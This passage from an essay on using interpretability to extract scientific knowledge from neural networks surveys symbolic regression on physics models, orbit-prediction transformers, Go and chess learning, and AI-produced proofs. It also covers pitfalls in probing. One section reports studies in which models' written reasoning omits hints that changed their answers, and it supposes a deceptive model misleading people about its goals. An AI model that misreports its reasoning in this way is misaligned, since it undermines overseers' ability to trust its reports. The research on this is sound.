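Physicists often want an equation rather than a list of visual features. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Miles Cranmer and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to extract one from a trained neural network.

They start with a network that works on pairs of objects. For planets, a small network φ takes the properties of two bodies, i and j, and produces a short list of numbers called a message. The model adds up the messages for each body, and a second small network, ψ, turns the total into a prediction, such as the body's acceleration:

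m_ij = φ(x_i, x_j)  
a_i = ψ(x_i, Σ_j m_ij)

During training, a penalty on the messages pushes the network to put the necessary information into as few numbers as possible. The researchers then record the messages for many pairs and run symbolic regression on them, a search that builds formulas out of variables, constants and operations such as division, and favours those that are both short and accurate. Finally, they can replace φ with the formula and adjust its constants.

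Suppose a trained network produces these messages (the numbers are invented):

| Product of the two masses | Distance | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

The formula "3 × product ÷ distance" fits the first row but gives 3 instead of 1.5 for the second. "3 × product ÷ distance²" fits all four rows, and it has the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The 3 has no physical meaning, because ψ can undo any scaling that φ applies. The search is manageable because the formula only has to describe one pair at a time, and finding a single formula for the paths of many bodies would be much harder.

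Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied this approach to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023). They trained a network on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, and the search returned Newton's law of gravitation. The method also estimated the bodies' masses, which the researchers had not supplied. However, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. The network therefore had to explain motion by forces between pairs of bodies, and only had to learn from the data how those forces depend on mass and distance.

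Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with no known formula to rediscover. Dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up most of the mass of the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. The team trained a network on a simulated universe to predict how concentrated the dark matter is around each halo, then extracted a new formula from the network. The formula adds up contributions from nearby halos, with heavier and closer halos contributing more. It was more accurate than the network on cases unlike the training data.

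This is a good example of a new result from a network's internals, and people can test the formula without the network. But the formula describes a simulation whose physical laws people had already programmed. It is a new shortcut for calculating what known physics implies, and someone would have to check it against observations of the real sky.

Networks with less physics built in have also rediscovered known science. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) designed a network called SciNet to find the few quantities that matter in a set of observations. According to APS Physics, it switched from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred description of the solar system without being programmed to. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, similarly says in its summary of a nuclear-physics project that the network rediscovered established knowledge. Such results are useful tests of a method, but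 in each case the researchers could recognise the answer.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose network would learn Newton's laws by itself. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always guessing the average.

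They then retrained the network slightly to output the force on a planet instead of its position. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples. If it already represented motion in terms of forces, a few examples should have been enough, but it predicted the other forces badly. They also trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for what it had learned. The correct answer is

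F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. On five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, and none of them was right. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass. The same search found the correct law in every sample when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

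The comparison was not quite fair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions contains little information about it. The transformer may have failed partly because it couldn't work out the masses. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the positions do provide.

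In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. After retraining on each, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for very similar ones. It had apparently learned rules that applied to particular kinds of orbit and did not carry over to other tasks.

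They found something similar in Othello. When they retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The network was originally trained only to predict the next move, and it seems to have learned only as much about the board as that required.

### Kepler or Newton?

The retraining tests show how a network adapts to a new task but do not reveal what its activations contain. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the transformer's internals to find out why it had failed.

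Part of the problem was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow strips and gave each strip its own code, as if it were a word. Neighbouring strips started with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn from the data that they were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe could read a strip's true position from its code with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

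Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller transformers on the coordinates themselves. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. The result depended on how many earlier positions a network could use:

| What probes tried to read | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
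| Size and shape of the ellipse | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. This is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits in the 17th century, before Newton explained them with forces. With two positions there is too little of the curve to fit, but the next position still follows from Newton's laws:

r(next) ≈ 2 r(now) − r(before) + Δt² × a, where a = −GM r / |r|³

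The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull over the time step Δt. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by Δt² gives (−0.04, 0), so the planet arrives at (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to that pull.

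Both kinds of network represent something true about orbits. The one that used ellipses predicted paths more accurately, since 100 noisy points locate a planet better than two, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant missing the one with Newton's law. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. They also knew to probe for force, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. They present the limit on earlier positions as a general assumption that requires little knowledge of the law, but someone looking for an unknown law might not know how many positions to allow. Because they relied on probes, their evidence shows that the networks contain this information, but not that they use it to make predictions.

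### Proteins, blood tests and single cells

Biology has fewer compact laws, so researchers there have mostly looked for features instead of formulas. Elana Simon and James Zou, in *InterPLM* (2025), trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They matched thousands of features in each layer to concepts that biologists had labelled in protein databases, such as the places where other molecules attach. Single neurons matched far fewer concepts. Some features responded consistently to a pattern with no existing label, and Simon and Zou used a language model to suggest descriptions for these features.

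The matches are good evidence that ESM-2 contains biological information nobody gave it directly. The unlabelled features are more interesting for discovery, but to test a suggested description of one, a biologist would have to alter the relevant part of a protein in the laboratory and see whether the protein's function changed as predicted.

In early 2026, the company Goodfire reported that a model built by another company, Prima Mente, relied heavily on the lengths of DNA fragments circulating in the blood to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire presented these lengths as a new class of biomarker. This is plausible because researchers already study fragment lengths to detect cancer. But the lengths can also depend on how a clinic collects and stores blood, so the result needs to be confirmed in patients from other clinics. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools and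 services, which gives it a commercial interest in such findings.

Results from models of single cells have been weaker. Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells, and biologists hoped the models would reveal which genes control which others. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes two studies that cast doubt on this. One found that the models' attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together. Two genes can be active together without either controlling the other, because a third may switch on both. In the other study, such models did no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when researchers disturb a gene.

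### Does explaining the model explain the world?

Posner and colleagues draw a general objection from cases like these: "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*." Training rewards accurate predictions, which a network can often make without representing the causes of what it predicts. If the network never learned a mechanism, no tool can extract it. They conclude that researchers should build models out of reusable mechanisms from the start, each consisting of some variables and a rule for how they change.

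The orbit experiments support much of this objection. Liu and colleagues found force only after they had changed how the network was trained, and Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's laws of motion before they began. But the objection applies more to causes than to other knowledge. A doctor can use a biomarker that indicates a disease without causing it, and Kepler's ellipses are real even though they don't explain why planets follow them. A network that predicts new data well has found some regularity, but its accuracy alone doesn't show what kind, or whether it would hold if conditions changed.

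A formula read from a network can also be clear but have no scientific meaning. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting it to knowledge of the subject, and argue that a discovery needs both. The formula cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), for example, is short and easy to calculate, but it doesn't correspond to anything in physics.

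In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept that a network may work differently from whatever produced its data. They argue that researchers should therefore treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the world and test it outside the network with new data, measurements or experiments. For example, if a cell model seems to represent gene A as controlling gene B, a biologist can suppress A in living cells and measure B.

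On this view, studying the model's internals carefully is still useful, because a precise account of what the model does gives researchers a precise hypothesis. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation a component performs, then predict which quantities will change when they disturb it and which will not. For example, a laboratory could use blood samples alone to test the claim that a component responds to short DNA fragments, whereas the claim that it matters for Alzheimer's disease gives the laboratory little to test.

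Delavari and colleagues had already worked in much this way. They used their pictures only as inspiration. Any idea that held up in tests on new photographs is a finding about eyes, even though nobody fully understands the network it came from.

A network's value as a source of hypotheses depends on how it compares with other sources. Five of the 14 hypotheses held up, but nobody asked ophthalmologists to write 14 of their own without seeing the pictures. If theirs had held up as often, the network's main contribution would have been to show that there was a difference to look for, and its accuracy had already shown that before anyone examined its internal representations.

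## Can the knowledge be had without looking inside?

People can often learn from a system by studying its outputs, as they did from the accuracy of Google's retina network. If the system can write, they can also ask it questions. Both approaches usually take less work than tracing circuits, and both work when a system's owners keep its weights private. Go players have studied outputs for ten years, first AlphaGo's games and later analysis by similar programs, and their play has improved.

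### What happened to professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the improvement in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both moves. The quality of the player's move is

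quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with win rates in percent. If KataGo gives its own move 55% and the player's move 52%, the quality is 97.

Quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also became more inventive. In each game, the team found the first move that produced a sequence absent from every earlier game in the database. Such moves tend to come later as the database grows, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier. They were also better than before. These are the average differences in quality from an ordinary move in the earlier period, allowing for who played the move and when in the game it came:

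| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Players used to lose about 0.6 percentage points when they left known sequences, and later they lost about 0.1. The team doesn't claim that novelty caused the improvement.

Players could have achieved much of this by memorising a program's moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory should not help. About 40% of moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. These results rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, but a player might still have memorised the program's second choice, or copied a habit that works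 in many positions without knowing why.

There is also evidence of copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners. The share made up by the four most common sequences rose from about 8–13% before 2017 to as high as 37% afterwards. The most popular sequence of the later period had almost never appeared before, but it soon reached 18.7%. This could mean that players had all found the best sequences, or that they were all copying the same programs. *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* describes players who train to reproduce a program's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand its thinking.

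In an interview with Frank Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse gave examples of both copying and understanding. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. According to Morse, Shin got through a notoriously complicated corner sequence in the second game because he had memorised KataGo's answers. But Morse also said that players had learned from programs that either side can break off a standard sequence at any point if a move elsewhere is worth more. Players can apply that general idea in positions no program has shown them.

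The timing leaves some doubt about how much of the change is due to AlphaGo and its successors. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* measures how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas on the board depend on one another. In professional games, this dependence was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that superhuman programs disrupted openings only modestly and briefly compared with four centuries of games. These results suggest that programs sped up some changes that were already under way. They don't contradict the rise in quality, since a player can improve without playing more varied or more complicated games.

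### Moves alone, or moves with variations?

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with the choices of Leela Zero, an open Go program released in October 2017. Between January 2014 and March 2020, the players' moves were on average 3.52 percentage points worse than the program's. The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and its games became public in 2016. It fell markedly after Leela Zero came out, but only in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

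The researchers attribute the delay to what players could see. AlphaGo showed them only its moves, so they had to guess the reasons behind them. Leela Zero also showed the other moves it had evaluated, its estimate of the winning chances after each, and how it predicted play would continue. A player could try a different move and see the program's reply. The researchers call this access to the program's "reasoning processes".

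South Korea's compulsory military service also provided a natural experiment. Players who were serving had little or no access to Go programs, and they did not improve over the same period.

These results support studying variations as well as moves, but they don't show that players needed access to the network's internals. Win rates and expected continuations are outputs, like the record DeepMind published for one of AlphaGo's moves against Fan Hui.

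The variations may not have been the main cause. Karlsson points out that an open program also let players practise with it as much as they liked. The military comparison can't separate the two explanations, because players in the army didn't have the program at all. They also had less time to study and could play in at most one tournament a month. A better test would give two groups equal practice against a program and show the variations to only one.

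Who gained most depends on what researchers measure. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019 and found that the gap to the best move fell by about 30% after the first public release of a superhuman program. Players improved mainly by making fewer and smaller serious errors, and less skilled professionals gained more than the best ones. But when Choi and colleagues studied corner sequences, they found that the strongest players took up the new patterns most. They suggest that because programs don't explain their moves, only very strong players can work out why a new pattern is good and how to follow it up. Both findings could be true, since it's easier to learn that a move is a mistake than to understand an unfamiliar plan.

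How a program presents its output can also matter. Morse says KataGo became popular for teaching because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a position, while earlier programs gave only a chance of winning.

### Explaining moves from their consequences

Variations show what happens after a move, but a player still has to work out what the good ones have in common. In October 2026, Press and Golubev presented BinProp, a method that uses language models to do this for chess without looking at an engine's activations.

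The test starts with two moves, one that keeps a modest advantage and one that loses it. Stockfish plays on from both. The positions reached after the good move are called positives, and those reached after the weaker move are called negatives. An explanation is a motif, a short program that returns "true" or "false" for any position. A good motif should return "true" for the positives and "false" for the negatives.

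Many motifs pass this test for trivial reasons. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two sets perfectly, but only because the good move happens to lead to positions with a pawn there. Press and Golubev therefore add "nearby negatives". To make these, they play the good move and part of its continuation, then have the same player make a weaker move that loses the advantage. The resulting boards look much like the positives and still have the pawn on d6, so the motif is wrongly true of them.

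Press and Golubev show the language model four positives and four negatives, then test its motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight new nearby negatives. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies, so a motif that is right on 7 of 8 positives, 6 of 8 negatives and 2 of 8 nearby negatives scores 25%. Taking the lowest accuracy keeps a motif from scoring well by always giving the same answer.

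When Press and Golubev simply asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, for motifs, it averaged 3.1%. With BinProp, the model first proposes general motifs one at a time, and a program checks each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For instance, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp collects the motifs that are more common in winning positions and don't largely duplicate others. To explain a particular move, it chooses motifs from this collection that are useful in general and also fit the examples. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% and also raised the scores of the other seven language models. In Go, Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

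The improvement is large, but the scores are still low. Because each kind has only eight positions, a function that answered at random would average about 35%. Unlike that function, real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so many score zero and a few score very high. The scores do seem to track something useful about chess. When Press and Golubev used sets of motifs to choose between continuations, sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often.

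They also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. The study did not measure whether players chose better moves after reading the explanations.

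BinProp did much better than a rival method that uses a network's internals. The rival applies probes for 21 chess concepts to Leela's activations and gives the most relevant concepts to a language model, which writes a commentary. It scored 5.1% when Fable 5 wrote the commentary. This result is weak evidence against looking inside, because the probes covered only concepts people already had, and Fable 5 had to translate the commentary into code before anyone could score it.

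Press and Golubev acknowledge that a high score would also not show how the engine chose its move. A motif about king safety could describe the advantage correctly even if the engine represented nothing like king safety and had calculated further than its rivals. This may not matter to a player who wants to improve, but it might matter to someone who wants to know what the engine will do in an unusual position.

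### Proofs that people can check

Some outputs contain their own justification. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set so that every clause, each made of up to three conditions, comes out true. The hypothesis was that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about exp(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. According to Scott Aaronson (2026), the model's method takes roughly

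exp(n / √log n)

steps. However small c is, √log n eventually exceeds 1/c as n grows, and from then on the new method is faster. This can take a very long time. If c is 0.1 and the formula is exact, n has to exceed e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The result therefore matters for theory and not for solving real problems.

The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People could also read the proof, and Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that researchers posted simpler ones within days. This is strong evidence that they learned from it, because they had to understand the idea well enough to produce arguments the model had not given them.

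Another AI proof, from November 2026, settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can answer certain questions about random data. The proof also has a Lean certificate. Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

But people can't always follow a correct proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced in November 2026 had 17 million lines of Lean, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. The computer check established that the theorem was true, but nobody could have read the whole proof to find out why. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed with his own computer checks. It would still fill about 1,500 pages, but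 a team could work through it.

Knowing why a theorem is true is different from knowing how the model found the proof. The refutation shows why 3-SAT has a faster method, but readers can learn little from it about what the model had learned that led it to try that method, or how many other ideas it had discarded. Human mathematicians also leave most of this out of their papers. Readers who only want the theorem don't need to know how the model searches, but it would help someone who wants to find the next theorem or know which problems the model is likely to get wrong.

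Most surprising outputs don't come with a proof. Proving that Move 37 was the best move would require showing that no alternative does better against perfect play, and there are too many continuations to check. KataGo produces only further estimates, which depend on the same kind of learned judgement that people are trying to explain.

### A principle from a computer's design

People can sometimes recover a general idea from a single output that isn't a proof. In 2016, the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues published a program called Melvin that designs experiments in quantum optics. It combines components such as crystals and mirrors, calculates what each arrangement would produce, and keeps useful arrangements as building blocks. When one design created a kind of entanglement that the team had not managed to achieve with their own designs, Krenn at first suspected a bug.

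The team eventually understood it by studying the design, and in 2017 they published the principle as "entanglement by path identity". It extends an arrangement that physicists had known since the early 1990s. In a simple version, a laser shines on two crystals, each of which can occasionally produce a pair of photons. Some property of each photon, such as how much its light wave twists, has the value 0 or 1. Both crystals produce pairs with the value 0, written |0,0⟩. Devices between the crystals change a pair from the first one to |1,1⟩, then send it along exactly the same paths that a pair from the second crystal would take. If one pair comes out, nothing reveals which crystal produced it, so quantum theory adds the two possibilities:

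(|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩) / √2

The two photons are now entangled. Measuring either one gives 0 or 1 at random, but the other always gives the same value. Neither crystal produced an entangled pair by itself. The entanglement comes from making the paths identical.

Once the physicists understood this, they could apply it to other numbers of photons and other properties without running Melvin again. So their account predicted new cases, and other people could learn it. They reached it without studying internal representations, and Melvin had no neural network to study.

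This was easier than explaining a move in Go. The design was a short list of components, and the physicists could calculate exactly what each one did to the light. They could also remove or change a component and see what happened. No one can calculate the effect of a Go stone in isolation like this, because its value depends on everything both players might do later.

### Asking the model

Unlike AlphaGo, language models can answer questions, and many write out their reasoning before they give an answer. If this reasoning described the computation accurately, people could get the knowledge by reading it.

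A model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it produced that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding two numbers by carrying the 1, but its internal features computed the sum differently. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simpler test. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. More recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the written part may reveal even less.

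A model's inaccurate report of how it reached an answer can still teach people something true. Carrying the 1 is a good way to add, and a child could learn it from Claude's explanation. But a researcher who relied on that explanation would mispredict which sums the model tends to get wrong, or what will happen if part of the network is damaged.

Researchers have also tried training models to report on themselves more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. One model might learn to give natural light in a flat a lot of weight and noise much less. The training examples contained only the choices, not the preferences. When the researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, the answers corresponded fairly well to the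 weights that best explained their choices. Further training on such questions made the reports more accurate, including reports about other kinds of choice.

This is encouraging, but the models' reports were checked against their behaviour, not their activations. A model could report the right weights without using anything like a weighted sum to make its choices. Barez and colleagues list the idea that models have privileged access to their own workings as one of the field's hypotheses, and treat validating self-reports as a separate problem.

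Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares self-reports with internals more directly. Lindsey added a concept vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing, so its successes were probably not guesses. The model's reports therefore sometimes depend on its internal state, but in this test it usually missed the change. Lindsey could score the reports only because he had access to the activations.

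In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim (a co-author of the grandmaster study) and her colleagues suggest that a model should actively help people understand it over many exchanges. Like a good teacher, it would learn what a person already knows, choose explanations to suit them, and correct misunderstandings as they appear. The measure of success would be what the person understands.

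Kim and her colleagues accept that this approach gives up completeness in exchange for interaction. It is also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change what the model says next, so two people may receive different lessons. Testing learners on new problems, as the grandmaster study did, would show whether they had learned something useful, but not whether the model itself uses the same idea. The approach also assumes that the model is trying to help, and Kim and her colleagues say the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety questions about models that might be deceptive. A deceptive model could teach someone sound chess or mathematics and still mislead them about its own goals.

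## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible false one?

Researchers can also reach a false explanation when no model is trying to deceive them, because their methods sometimes produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because the neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

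### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned in training, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some directions in the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with positive reviews.

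A fairer test applies the same method to the trained network and to many random copies of it:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If seven of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. In a test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies, probes for sentiment clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. The gap widened in later layers, so a larger test might find a difference. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

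This comparison rules out the explanation that a high score comes only from the input and the network's layout, and not from training. It doesn't show that the information is absent, since a word's part of speech is often obvious from the word itself.

The explanations this comparison can rule out also depend on which parts of the model researchers randomise. In another experiment, the team probed a small language model for the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer and randomised everything after them. The probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. It did better on the trained layers, so they had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

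Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with others trained on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then judged from the description whether the words marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that repeated words could not be identified from their vectors.

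The two kinds of network do have different features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on a given word. A feature that responds to one word has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an H of 3. H rose with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The random networks' features were mostly detectors for one or a few words, which are easy to describe but reveal nothing about what a network has learned. The problem may also be smaller in games. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

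### One network, many explanations

Even when a network has learned something, several explanations may fit it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

A researcher who wants the circuit behind the output might delete parts of the network and keep the smallest part that still gives the right answers. Deleting B changes nothing, and neither does deleting A. The search therefore returns two smallest circuits, "A alone" and "B alone". A and B are interchangeable, so no preference for simplicity can decide between them, and both circuits leave out half of what the network does. Forcing the nodes to particular values settles the matter:

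| Test | Network's output | If only A counts | If only B counts | If both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The example is easy because the researcher knows which nodes to force. In a large network, a backup route may operate only on some inputs. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later parts partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

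What a part computes can be as uncertain as which parts matter. The function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it with two neurons, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output (3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If neuron 1 counts as "on" above 0.5 and neuron 2 above 1, neuron 1 is an OR gate (on when at least one input is 1) and neuron 2 is an AND gate (on only when both are 1). The network then computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But if the thresholds are 1.5 and 0.25 instead, neuron 1 is the AND gate and neuron 2 is the OR gate, and "OR but not AND" still gives the right answer for all four inputs.

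Activation patching can distinguish between the two readings. If neuron 1 is given its value from the inputs 1, 1 and neuron 2 its value from 0, 0, the output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0 = 6, which counts as 1. Under the first reading, OR is on and AND is off, so the output should be 1, which it is. Under the second, AND is on and OR is off, so the output should be 0.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 parts of it that could each compute XOR alone, and they could label the gates in each part in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping values between runs to find neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. Both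 algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so even interventions did not narrow the explanations to one.

Wider networks made the problem worse, with the median number of circuit-based explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four, probably because it had less spare capacity.

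The counts overstate the number of different ideas, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But the two algorithms are different, and both passed. Méloux and colleagues note that the difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities and always make the same predictions. However, explanations that have only agreed so far may disagree on the next test, as the rival accounts of group multiplication did.

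### Matching any algorithm to any network

Swapping values between runs is among the strictest tests available, but it can also become meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how, for a method that tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "is at least one input 1?"
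2. A reversible translation turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each step.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the numbers for one step from one run into the other, translates the result back into activations and lets the network finish.
4. The algorithm undergoes the same swap. The score is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

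The weakness is in the second step. Suppose a layer gives the four possible inputs of XOR the activations 7, 3, 9 and 4, which have nothing to do with OR or AND. If the translation can be any function, it can map each activation back to its input, compute OR and AND itself, and return them as the layer's contents. After the swap, it can select whichever activation makes the network produce the required output. The network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce every output from that layer.

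Sutter and colleagues prove that, under these and other fairly mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network. They also tested this matching on language models, using the task of completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of trials.

Allowing only linear translations prevents the trick, but the method then misses anything the network stores in a non-linear form. Hewitt and Liang's flexible probes posed the same dilemma. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how powerful the translation may be, but they found that simpler translations became sufficient as training went on. That suggests comparing how complicated a translation each network needs, instead of asking only whether one exists. Even when the match is perfect, agreement under interventions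 doesn't establish where in the network each step is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

### What a dictionary of features leaves out

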